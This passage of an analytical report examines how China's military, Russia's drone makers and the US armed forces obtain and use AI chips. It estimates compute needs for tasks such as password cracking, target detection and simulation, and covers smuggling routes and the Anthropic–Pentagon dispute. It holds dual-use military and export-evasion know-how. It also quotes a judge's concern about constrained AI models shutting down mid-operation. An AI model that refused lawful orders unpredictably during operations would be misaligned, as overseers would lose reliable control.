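Much of the recent evidence concerns universities. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. C4ADS says the true number is almost certainly higher, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

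Many of these purchases may have nothing to do with the military. The stated purposes in C4ADS's examples include medical AI at a Peking University hospital and remote control of a container terminal. C4ADS says the university has "indirect ties" to the defence industry, as do many large universities in any country.

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an is a stronger case. It is one of the Seven Sons, does research on military aircraft and missiles, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Baptista found an October 2026 record of the university buying two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), or about $61,500 a chip, which is probably well above what licensed buyers paid. But the buyer was the university's management school, and the record doesn't confirm delivery or show where the chips came from, as EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) notes.

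People disagree about whether to count universities such as Northwestern Polytechnical, one of the Seven Sons, as part of the military. In The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, a graduate of Beihang, another of the Seven Sons, said defence work was a small part of what the university did and compared it to American universities that take Pentagon money. In 2019, a minority of Northwestern Polytechnical's employed graduates (26%) worked for defence contractors. But CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found the Seven Sons among the top winners of Chinese military contracts for AI. Northwestern Polytechnical has also asked for servers to process data collected by drones. Most of the records The Wire China reviewed don't state what the goods are for.

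### Renting instead of buying

The PLA can also use chips it does not own. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for computing time to Paratera, a company that rents out other people's machines as well as its own. The chips are in a Chinese data centre, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. The American remote access rule of November 2026 is aimed mainly at data centres abroad and can do little about chips already in China.

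Renting is also cheap. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan apiece. That is half the price of the management school's two chips. The cybersecurity school planned to use the servers to adapt AI models and train them by reinforcement learning.

Those contracts came months before the first licensed H200s reached Chinese companies. The rented chips must therefore have been outside China or have entered it without a licence, unless the supplier failed to provide them. The records contain little information about where the servers were.

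### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia says the purchases are too small to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far beyond anything in WireScreen's records. He also said China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare", and that it would make no sense for the PLA to depend on American technology. He had earlier told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand chips don't make anything new possible and would be useless for military work without support and maintenance.

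Some evidence suggests that the PLA is turning to Chinese chips. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a defence think tank in Washington, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025. He found that the military was increasingly using contractors that claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters couldn't confirm this independently, though it did find PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips. The contractors also have a commercial reason to say their hardware is all Chinese, because Chinese rules encourage the military to buy domestic products. WireScreen found that military buyers often wanted Nvidia chips inside Chinese-branded servers, so a server's brand isn't good evidence of which chips it contains.

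The same universities mentioned the A100 in 35 of the patent applications that Reuters reviewed and Huawei's Ascend chips in 15. Patents take time to write, so these counts may reflect what laboratories had a few years earlier more than what they would buy now.

### How much computing did the PLA order?

The available records don't give a total number of chips, but a rough estimate is possible. An A100 has about 32% of an H100's arithmetic speed. One assumption is that each node in the cluster held eight A100s. Each node cost about 835,000 yuan, and a university in Wuhan recently paid 86,000 yuan for each of four A100s, so eight would have taken up most of the money. Another assumption is that each of the other records was for a single server with eight chips, a common size for a laboratory. At the rate Northwestern Polytechnical paid, the rental contract would cover about 210 H200s for a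 year.

| Orders | Assumption | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| NUDT cluster | 474 nodes with eight A100s each | 1,200 |
| A100 and A800 records | 247 servers with eight chips each | 620 |
| H100 and H800 records | 75 servers with eight chips each | 600 |
| Paratera contract | 20 million yuan, spent within a year | 210 |
| Total | | about 2,600 |

The university purchases that C4ADS and Baptista describe would add only about a hundred.

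The total could easily be several times too high or too low. Some tenders failed and some records may describe the same purchase, which would inflate the total. But secret purchases don't appear in the records, and some orders were for more than one server. Even if the PLA ordered ten times as much, it would have 26,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the 100,000 chips that Nvidia mentions.

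These numbers also support Nvidia's claim about domestic supply. At its late-2025 rate, Huawei shipped 2,600 H100-equivalents in about two days and 26,000 in less than three weeks. Huawei made far fewer AI chips in 2020 and 2021, so the older orders are stronger evidence of a need for American chips than the recent ones are.

### What 2,600 H100s can do

Although 2,600 H100-equivalents wouldn't be enough to train a leading AI model in 2026, most of the tasks in the records need much less.

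Password cracking can start with a single server, because each guess is a separate calculation. The letters, digits and symbols on an English keyboard allow about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ eight-character passwords. Suppose a chip can test 50 billion a second, a plausible rate for passwords stored with old, weak methods. If the four servers in the hashcat order had eight chips each, they could try every possibility in a little over an hour. A ninth character would increase that to four or five days, and a tenth to more than a year. For each extra character, the Cyberspace Force would need 95 times as many chips to finish in the same time, so buying more chips soon stops helping much.

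A small laboratory can also adapt a published AI model. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* found at least seven military-linked universities seeking access to H200s, often just one eight-chip server. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said one such server was enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for developing autonomous weapons or for cyber operations. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, and an engineer can adapt such a model by training a small set of additional parameters.

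War games may not need much computing power either. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their system, built on a DeepSeek model, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. If it is true, nearly all the time saved comes from replacing people with a computer. With chips ten times slower, the work would take eight minutes, which would hardly matter to planners used to waiting two days.

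A small order can now buy substantial computing power for simulating airflow. In April 2026 an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical University bought time on at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid simulations, for 375,000 yuan (about $53,000). Twenty-four A100s can together reach about 470 teraflops in 64-bit matrix arithmetic, though an airflow program would use only part of that speed. The computer that China's hypersonics centre in Mianyang unveiled in 2016 could reach about a petaflop, roughly twice as much.

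Nuclear weapon simulation is the most demanding of the listed tasks, but five servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100s each would exceed Blue Pacific, the American weapons laboratories' best machine of 1998, in both speed and memory. NUDT's full cluster of 3,792 A100s would peak at about 74 petaflops, less than 3% of El Capitan. China already has faster machines that use its own processors, so the cluster probably makes Chinese scientists' work more convenient without making anything new possible.

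The same cluster could also train a language model from scratch. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take the cluster three months, or perhaps six because the A100 lacks the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used. The model would be about as good as the best free Chinese model of late 2024, but the PLA can download better ones.

Nvidia is right that these orders couldn't support a leading AI developer, but a few dozen chips are enough for useful military work. That doesn't by itself make a good case for controls, because if a task needs only 24 chips, the PLA can probably do it on Huawei's chips or smuggled Nvidia ones.

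Controls would matter more if the PLA wanted AI on a large scale, for example to assist hundreds of thousands of staff or to analyse video from every drone and satellite as it arrives. Its doctrine suggests that it does, since PLA writers describe "intelligentised warfare", in which AI supports weapons, command and logistics. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that the chips behind large language models already help this effort, directly and indirectly, and that the United States should keep its restrictions. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models, so the military was at least beginning to use large general-purpose models. The largest order WireScreen documented is far too small to support intelligentised warfare across a whole army.

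### Slower purchases

WireScreen concludes that the controls caused "friction" but didn't cut off the PLA's access to American chips. The best evidence of friction comes from the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the Cyberspace Force that has been on the Entity List since 2019. After the 2022 and 2023 rules, some of its tenders for American AI hardware failed, and it had to revise and reissue them. Other units accepted lower specifications. Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt, by renting and by using a wider range of suppliers and middlemen. The 374 firms in WireScreen's study range from large listed companies to businesses with one employee.

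The number of records is an unreliable measure of the slowdown, because it would fall if a unit stopped naming Nvidia in its notices but bought just as many chips. Failed tenders and lower specifications are better evidence, because a buyer has no obvious reason to fake them. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at NUDT, has also said that American restrictions affected its AI research "to some degree".

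*Silicon Twist*, an earlier CSET study, warned that even a nationwide embargo on AI chips could have serious limitations and might harm American interests. The procurement records support the warning about limitations but contain nothing about harm to American interests.

Congress's advisers are more positive about the controls. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the report accuses China of trying to evade export controls to get chips for its military programme, and finds that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail those of Nvidia and AMD. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, reports that the commission calls the resulting gap in compute "substantial,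 largely due to U.S. export controls". This is plausible for China as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the PLA itself is short of chips.

The small size of the PLA's known orders is therefore hard to interpret. Nvidia takes it as a sign that the military doesn't need American chips. It could also mean that the controls are working, since a middleman who can find four servers may be unable to find thousands. The PLA's orders for Huawei chips would be a better measure of its demand, because American export controls don't stop it from buying them. If those orders are small too, the PLA probably doesn't want much AI computing yet. If they are very large, the controls may have kept it from buying American chips on the same scale.

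## Small chips in drones and missiles

The Chinese orders were mostly for data centre chips. A weapon that has to find its own target usually carries something much smaller and cheaper. Investigators in Ukraine have repeatedly taken Nvidia's Jetson modules out of crashed Russian drones. A Jetson is a complete computer about the size of a bank card. Nvidia sells it for robots, smart cameras and student projects.

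### Inside the wreckage

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone responsible had picked its final target without a human operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times article. The drones carried cameras but no antennas and sent no radio signals. They contained Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars. The software was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the code and see the terrain pictures the drone used to stay on course. They think an operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where it looked for objects such as propane tanks.

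This account comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed modules in two similar drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Still, a drone with no antenna can't receive commands by radio, so the main claim is plausible. Ukraine is also testing AI that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

An earlier Russian drone, the V2U, carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the summer of 2025 had mobile phone modems, but those from that autumn had none, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the drone probably finds its way by comparing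 camera pictures with stored images of the ground. It reportedly recognises targets with YOLOv5, a free program that draws boxes around objects in a picture. Its processor is a $249 Jetson Orin, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*.

In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported another Jetson Orin, this time in Russia's new S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) makes clear that the agency wants tighter sanctions, which gives it a reason to stress foreign parts. But the agency also publishes photographs and chip markings that outsiders can check. The find doesn't show what the module did in the missile.

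The agency's database held more than 5,350 electronic parts from Russian weapons in January 2026. Bondar picked out 705 drone parts that could support AI, of which 465 were processors. The 465 include every processor that could in theory run AI software, so many may have done other jobs. American companies made about 57% of the processors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of all 705 parts. Some of the processors were very ordinary. According to UNITED24 Media, Russia has used the Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, in its Geran attack drones since 2023.

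Much of the AI in use is also simpler than the V2U's. In the basic Molniya, the type of drone that later hit Zaporizhzhia, an operator chooses the target, and the software keeps following that patch of the image if jamming cuts the radio link. The software doesn't distinguish a tank from a tractor. The early Molniya cost about $300, while the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian drone, costs about $50,000. Russia reportedly launched 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets in September 2025.

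Ukraine uses similar guidance. It raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, so a target that would take eight or nine drones can be hit with one or two. These figures come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to be optimistic. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 such drones, about 0.5% of the number it built that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million.

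### Why a small chip is enough

A drone's chip only runs a model that has already been trained, and the model is small. The standard "large" version of YOLOv5 has about 47 million parameters, which take up 47 megabytes at 8 bits each. It needs about 109 billion operations to search one 640-by-640-pixel picture for objects. Searching 30 pictures a second takes 3.3 trillion operations a second, about a tenth of the dense 8-bit speed of the cheapest Orin module. The "small" version needs less than a sixth as many operations.

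The table compares two Jetson modules with the H200. The speeds are Nvidia's headline figures, which assume the chip can skip many zeros, and the H200's price is an estimate.

| | Jetson Orin Nano | Jetson Orin NX | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 67 | 100 | 3,958 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 8 | 16 | 141 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 102 | 102 | 4,800 |
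| Maximum power (watts) | 25 | 25 | 700 |
| Price | $249 | a few hundred dollars | about $25,000 |

With the motors off, a drone's 200-watt-hour battery would run an H200 for 17 minutes and a Jetson Orin NX for eight hours. The drone can't use an H200 in a distant data centre, because the enemy jams its radio link. The Orin NX scores about 400 on TPP, the measure of computing performance in the American chip rules, which is a quarter of the lowest level the rules cover.

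For the price of one H200, an army could put an Orin Nano in each of a hundred drones. It couldn't train a large language model on those hundred modules, because they have too little memory and no fast links between them. Even a million modules could do only about as much arithmetic as 17,000 H100s, a fifth of the estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, and the army would lose a module with every drone that hit its target.

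### The case against compute thresholds

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that weapons like these show American policy measures the wrong thing. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the compute behind it. The paper traces this belief to research showing that language models improve predictably with scale. Officials needed a measure, and compute was easy to count. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, cited biological weapons and cyberattacks as concerns but applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

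Gupta and Reddie object that danger depends on data, algorithms and compute together, and on how someone intends to use them. A compute threshold therefore misses small, dangerous models while covering large, harmless ones. In a war of attrition, a side gains by destroying expensive equipment with cheap weapons, so a small model that helps a drone costing thousands of dollars destroy a system costing millions may matter more than a far larger general-purpose model.

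The paper's best example is Ukraine, whose forces run models with millions of parameters on Jetson Orins. It puts the Orin at about a fourteenth of an H200's computing power. That figure fits Nvidia's largest Orin module, but the cheaper ones in the table are 40 to 60 times slower than an H200, which makes the example stronger.

Their naval example is weaker. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley found a Chinese collection of 608 labelled pictures on a public website. It was called *Zhousidun*, or "Zeus's shield", the Chinese name for the American Aegis air defence system. Most of the pictures showed American destroyers, with boxes drawn around the radars and missile launchers. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, trained a free object detector on 557 of the pictures, using ten Nvidia P100 chips, a 2016 model.

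The detector scored 0.926 on the remaining 51 pictures, where 1 means finding every part with no false alarms. It scored only 0.45 on computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea. In those views, 87% of its marks were right, but it missed about three-quarters of the parts. It missed 82% in views from above, as a satellite would see the ship. The artificial look of the test pictures may have caused some of the drop. The researchers thought it unlikely that any military would use such a model. They couldn't tell whether a naval scientist or an undergraduate had assembled the picture collection, although the 2026 paper states as fact that it was made for targeting. The experiment shows how few resources someone needs to start work on a targeting model, but it doesn't show that China has one that works.

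The paper also cites language models that Tencent and DeepSeek trained on chips that complied with the export rules. But DeepSeek still needed about two thousand fast H800s, so its case is better evidence that the rules set the threshold badly than that computing power doesn't matter.

Some supporters of compute controls, including Sastry and colleagues and the CNAS researchers, had already conceded the point about small models, and Gupta and Reddie don't claim that compute is irrelevant. The two sides disagree about how much of the military danger comes from large models.

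Their political argument is that thresholds drift when nobody has defined the harm they should prevent. Their examples are the H200 sales and the end of the diffusion framework, which the Commerce Department justified by citing the framework's burden on industry and diplomacy. With a definition, officials would at least have had to say which danger they were accepting, though that probably wouldn't have stopped a president who wanted a trade deal.

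### Training and updating a target detector

The detector in the naval experiment, YOLOv8-large, needs about 165 billion operations to examine one picture, and about three times as many to train on it. Training went through the experiment's 557 pictures 200 times, which took about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ operations in total. The threshold in Biden's order was nearly two billion times higher than that total. An H100 working at a tenth of its 16-bit speed would finish the training in about ten minutes.

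Training such a detector from scratch takes longer. The same H100 would need three or four days to make 500 passes over 118,000 ordinary photographs. A developer can skip this step by downloading a model that already recognises vehicles and boats.

Good pictures for training drone software are harder to get than computing time. Ukraine's defence ministry relied on volunteers and private companies to help label its drone footage, and wrote common rules to keep the labels consistent. It lets approved manufacturers train models on selected parts of the footage. The Ukrainian company behind Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, needs about a week to record enough of a new weapon's sound, and can then update every station remotely. Russia's Kronshtadt Group offers a system for retraining drone software at air bases or in the field.

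Russia is the best evidence that a country can build drones and missiles with little computing power. Under its national strategy, Russia aims to expand its capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop by 2030. The starting capacity is equivalent to about 74 H100 chips if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1,100 if it refers to 64-bit. The figure may leave out private and smuggled machines, but even ten times as much capacity would be small compared with that of the United States or China.

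### Work that grows with the army

The software in a drone needs the same computing power however many other drones are flying, but the computing needed for intelligence work grows with the number of cameras. Ukraine's battlefield information system, Delta, takes in tens of terabytes of video, sound and text a day. Analysing footage takes so much computing that the ministry reserves some of its automated analysis for the images people find hardest to read, such as those taken from high altitude.

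With 17 H100s running at a tenth of their rated 8-bit speed, an army could use the large version of YOLOv5 to search live video from 1,000 drones, if the pictures were as small as those a drone uses. At 4K resolution, which has 20 times as many pixels, it would need about 340. A general-purpose model that could answer an officer's questions about the video would need far more.

Planning with language models also takes data centre chips, although an army doesn't have to train the models itself. Bondar reports that Russian developers adapt published models, such as Meta's Llama and China's Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use, so their demand for chips depends mostly on how many people use the software.

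Cyber work probably depends most on having the best model, because a model that finds one unknown flaw in common software may let attackers into thousands of networks, while a slightly better target detector hits only a few more lorries. Published models still trail closed ones in cybersecurity, which suggests that access to leading models, and so to large clusters, matters for this work. Gupta and Reddie list cyberattack among the dangers they want to test for, but their best evidence comes from drones, where compute matters least.

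### Could officials test for danger?

Gupta and Reddie would call an AI system weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. The harm can be physical, digital or psychological. The definition also covers systems that give one side an asymmetric advantage in conflict or materially help someone achieve any of these effects. It excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets.

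Officials would measure capability with practical tests that specify the data, scoring, conditions and hardware. A targeting test, for example, might count how many vehicles a model finds when the camera is damaged. Chipmakers would have to lend new hardware for testing before they could get export licences, and owners of large private datasets would have to supply samples. If a dangerous task turned out to run on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds.

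A $249 Jetson module can run a drone's target detector, so the threshold would have to fall below the Jetson, and a rule that low would also cover many phones and laptops. Controlling the model would be no easier, because YOLO's developers give it away as a 47-megabyte file, which customs officers can't stop. The definition is also hard to apply to software that anyone can retrain in ten minutes, because a detector for cars is already close to a detector for armoured vehicles.

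Tests are more practical for a large model that one company still controls. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) sets limits on a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using data on past cases, such as how often people who had a CBRN agent went on to use it. A developer could run such a test before release, well before any export. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers might tune their models to pass and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck.

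### How ordinary chips reach Russia

American sanctions on Russia cover much less powerful chips than the AI chip rules for China do, but they still haven't kept Nvidia's Jetsons out. Nvidia closed its Russian offices in 2022. The Jetson version in the S-71M missile came out a year later, so it must have reached Russia through a third party, as OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out. Nvidia explained that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels".

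End-use controls are weak when goods are resold several times. Nvidia may sell a module to a distributor, who sells it to a robotics company, which resells it used. Only the last seller might learn that it will go into a drone. TechSpot reports that smugglers relabel the modules as consumer gadgets and send them in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Turkey. The location checks that some researchers propose for data centre chips wouldn't help, because a drone without an antenna can't respond to them.

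American investigators estimated that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia this way in 2023. That is a tiny fraction of Nvidia's sales, but it would buy 68,000 Orin Nanos at list price. A third of that money would buy enough modules for ten months of Molniya-2 launches at the September 2025 rate.

Larger machines also reach Russia. India has not joined the Western sanctions, so Indian law allows its companies to export computers there. Bondar cites reports from 2024 of servers with Nvidia chips and other advanced parts worth $300 million, some of which went through companies that make medicines. The United States has since sanctioned some Indian firms. The threat of sanctions deters an established exporter more than a shell company, which can close and reopen under another name.

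The sanctions have had some effect. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia still can't fully replace foreign high-technology parts with its own (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, 2026). Kronshtadt, which makes large military drones, was reportedly heading for bankruptcy by August 2025. Bondar lists sanctions among the causes, along with debt, the loss of an investor and dependence on state contracts. The Molniya's designers avoided much of this trouble by using foam, plywood and civilian electronics available from many suppliers. Sanctions therefore seem to have hurt Russia's large, complicated drones more than the cheap ones it launches by the thousand.

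## Commercial AI in the American armed forces

The United States has far more computing power than Russia or China, but its armed forces own very little of it. They depend mostly on commercial cloud and chatbot companies for AI. In February 2026, one of those companies, Anthropic, refused to let the military use its models without limits, and the two sides are still in court.

### Where the Pentagon gets its computing

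The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has its own supercomputers for work such as simulating airflow and forecasting weather at sea, but they are modest. Blueback, which the Navy announced in 2024, has a peak speed of less than 20 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. In theory, 300 H100 chips could match that.

For most other purposes, the department rents computing power. In December 2022 it awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which runs until 2028. Cloud companies run separate data centres, known as classified regions, for secret and top secret work. The hardware is much the same as in their commercial data centres, but the networks are cut off from the public internet and the staff need security clearances.

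The department also buys access to general-purpose models. In mid-2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI for AI agents that would help with combat, intelligence and office work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how The Intercept, a news site, had to sue to get records of the companies' military work.

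In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy with seven leading projects, including AI agents for managing battles and a chatbot service for the whole department. It called for new models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Under that wording, a supplier can't forbid a lawful use.

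### A chatbot and a targeting system

The chatbot service, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, a senior official said it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About 3 million soldiers and civilian employees have access.

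Much of the work is ordinary paperwork, such as generating reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a task force is also fitting GenAI.mil into the routines of Army units such as the 82nd Airborne Division.

A chat service of this size needs few chips. Suppose each of 2 million users receives 20,000 words a day, all within eight working hours, and one H100 can generate 1,000 words a second when it serves many people at once. The whole department would need about 1,400 H100s, roughly equivalent to the computing power Huawei shipped in a day in late 2025. The PLA could therefore easily run a similar service on Chinese chips.

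Maven is much closer to combat. It began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video, and Google left after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir, a data analysis company, now supplies the main software. The software combines satellite pictures, drone video and other reports on one map, marks possible targets and sends the ones officers approve to units that can strike them. Palantir's contract began at $480 million in 2024. A year later, the department raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion, and by then the system had more than 20,000 users.

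CSET reported in 2024 that about 20 people at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The estimate comes from the corps itself, which had practised with the software for years. It is still the best sign that AI can change how an army works. The corps achieved this result with software that combined existing data, long before the current generation of models.

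### How small the military share is

The department doesn't publish the number of AI chips it uses, but its contracts allow a rough upper estimate. The table assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent. It includes El Capitan, the nuclear laboratories' largest machine, whose roughly 44,000 processors are each about as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Source of computing | Generous assumption | H100-equivalents |
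|---|---|---|
| Four model contracts of 2025 | All $800 million spent on chips in one year | 46,000 |
| Shared cloud contract | $9 billion spread over five and a half years, all spent on AI chips | 93,000 |
| El Capitan | The whole machine counts as military AI | 44,000 |
| Total | | 183,000 |

If the United States has three-quarters of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, its total is about 11 million, and the military share is 1.6%. The share from known contracts must be lower, because the contract sums are spending limits and much of the cloud money pays for storage and ordinary servers. The intelligence agencies' secret machines would raise the military share by an unknown amount, but even if they doubled it, it would be little more than 3%.

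When analysts count American compute as a military asset, they are mostly counting chips used to write emails, recommend videos and train new commercial models. The revenue from these chips adds to military strength indirectly, by funding better models that the armed forces can buy. The chips themselves add to it directly only if the government can take them over.

### Calling up civilian chips

American governments have redirected civilian industry before. Presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies fill defence orders ahead of civilian ones. Under a separate arrangement, airlines promise aircraft for emergencies in return for government business. The Pentagon called up those aircraft for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from Kabul.

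Cloud companies could make a similar promise. A tenth of American AI compute would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, six times the generous estimate of what the military has now. Eighteen per cent would equal all the AI compute China was thought to have at the end of 2025. China's government has more direct power over its companies, but it would have much less compute to draw on.

It is less clear how the armed forces would use a million extra chips. They couldn't put secret data on most of them, because ordinary data centres lack the cleared staff and isolated networks it requires. Training a new model takes months, and a short war might end before the model was ready. The extra chips would be most useful for work that splits into many separate jobs and needs few secrets, such as searching common software for flaws, but they couldn't make up for a shortage of missiles.

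The call-up would also disrupt hospitals, banks and the military's own contractors, which all use the same clouds. A sensible government would start with the chips that AI companies use for research, because customers wouldn't notice they were gone for a while. It would still need the companies' engineers to run the machines and the models. The Anthropic case is the first real test of how much a government can demand from these companies.

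### The dispute with Anthropic

The Department of War began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

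Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The department cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor (Clearinghouse case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 6 March officials received orders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. OpenAI had meanwhile reached an agreement to supply models for classified systems, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company (*Our agreement with The Department of War*).

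The Pentagon argues that a democratic government, acting within the law, should decide how its forces fight. A commander can't stop mid-operation to ask whether a supplier regards a weapon as autonomous. A model's maker also keeps more control than the maker of a chip or a tank, because it can train the model to refuse some requests. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this concern in September, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier the military relies on can't keep control over lawful uses.

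Anthropic answers that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also objects to the penalty. The department could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor, but it instead used a procurement law that Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes as rarely used. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It pointed out that the department was calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

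The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two prohibitions would have barely restricted it in practice, which makes the designation look excessive. But it also means that the disagreement was mainly about who decides how the military may use Claude, which gave the Pentagon a reason to care about even a limit it never expected to reach.

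The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck one down as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Claude therefore remains excluded from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but contractors may use it for other work. Some may stop using it altogether rather than separate the two kinds of work. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

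Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed several panels that sided with the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

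Whatever the judges decide, the dispute has shown the limits of each side's power. Anthropic could refuse its consent, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from punishing it and turning to other suppliers, though replacing the company took time. The 180 days ended on 2 September. By the following week, about 90% of the classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, and officials expected to move the rest by October, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

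The switch was possible because several American companies sell models of similar quality. A government that depended on one company with a long lead would be in a much weaker position. Signs of this appeared in June, when civilian agencies were asking for Anthropic's Mythos model despite the attempted ban (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*).

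### What large-scale computing buys

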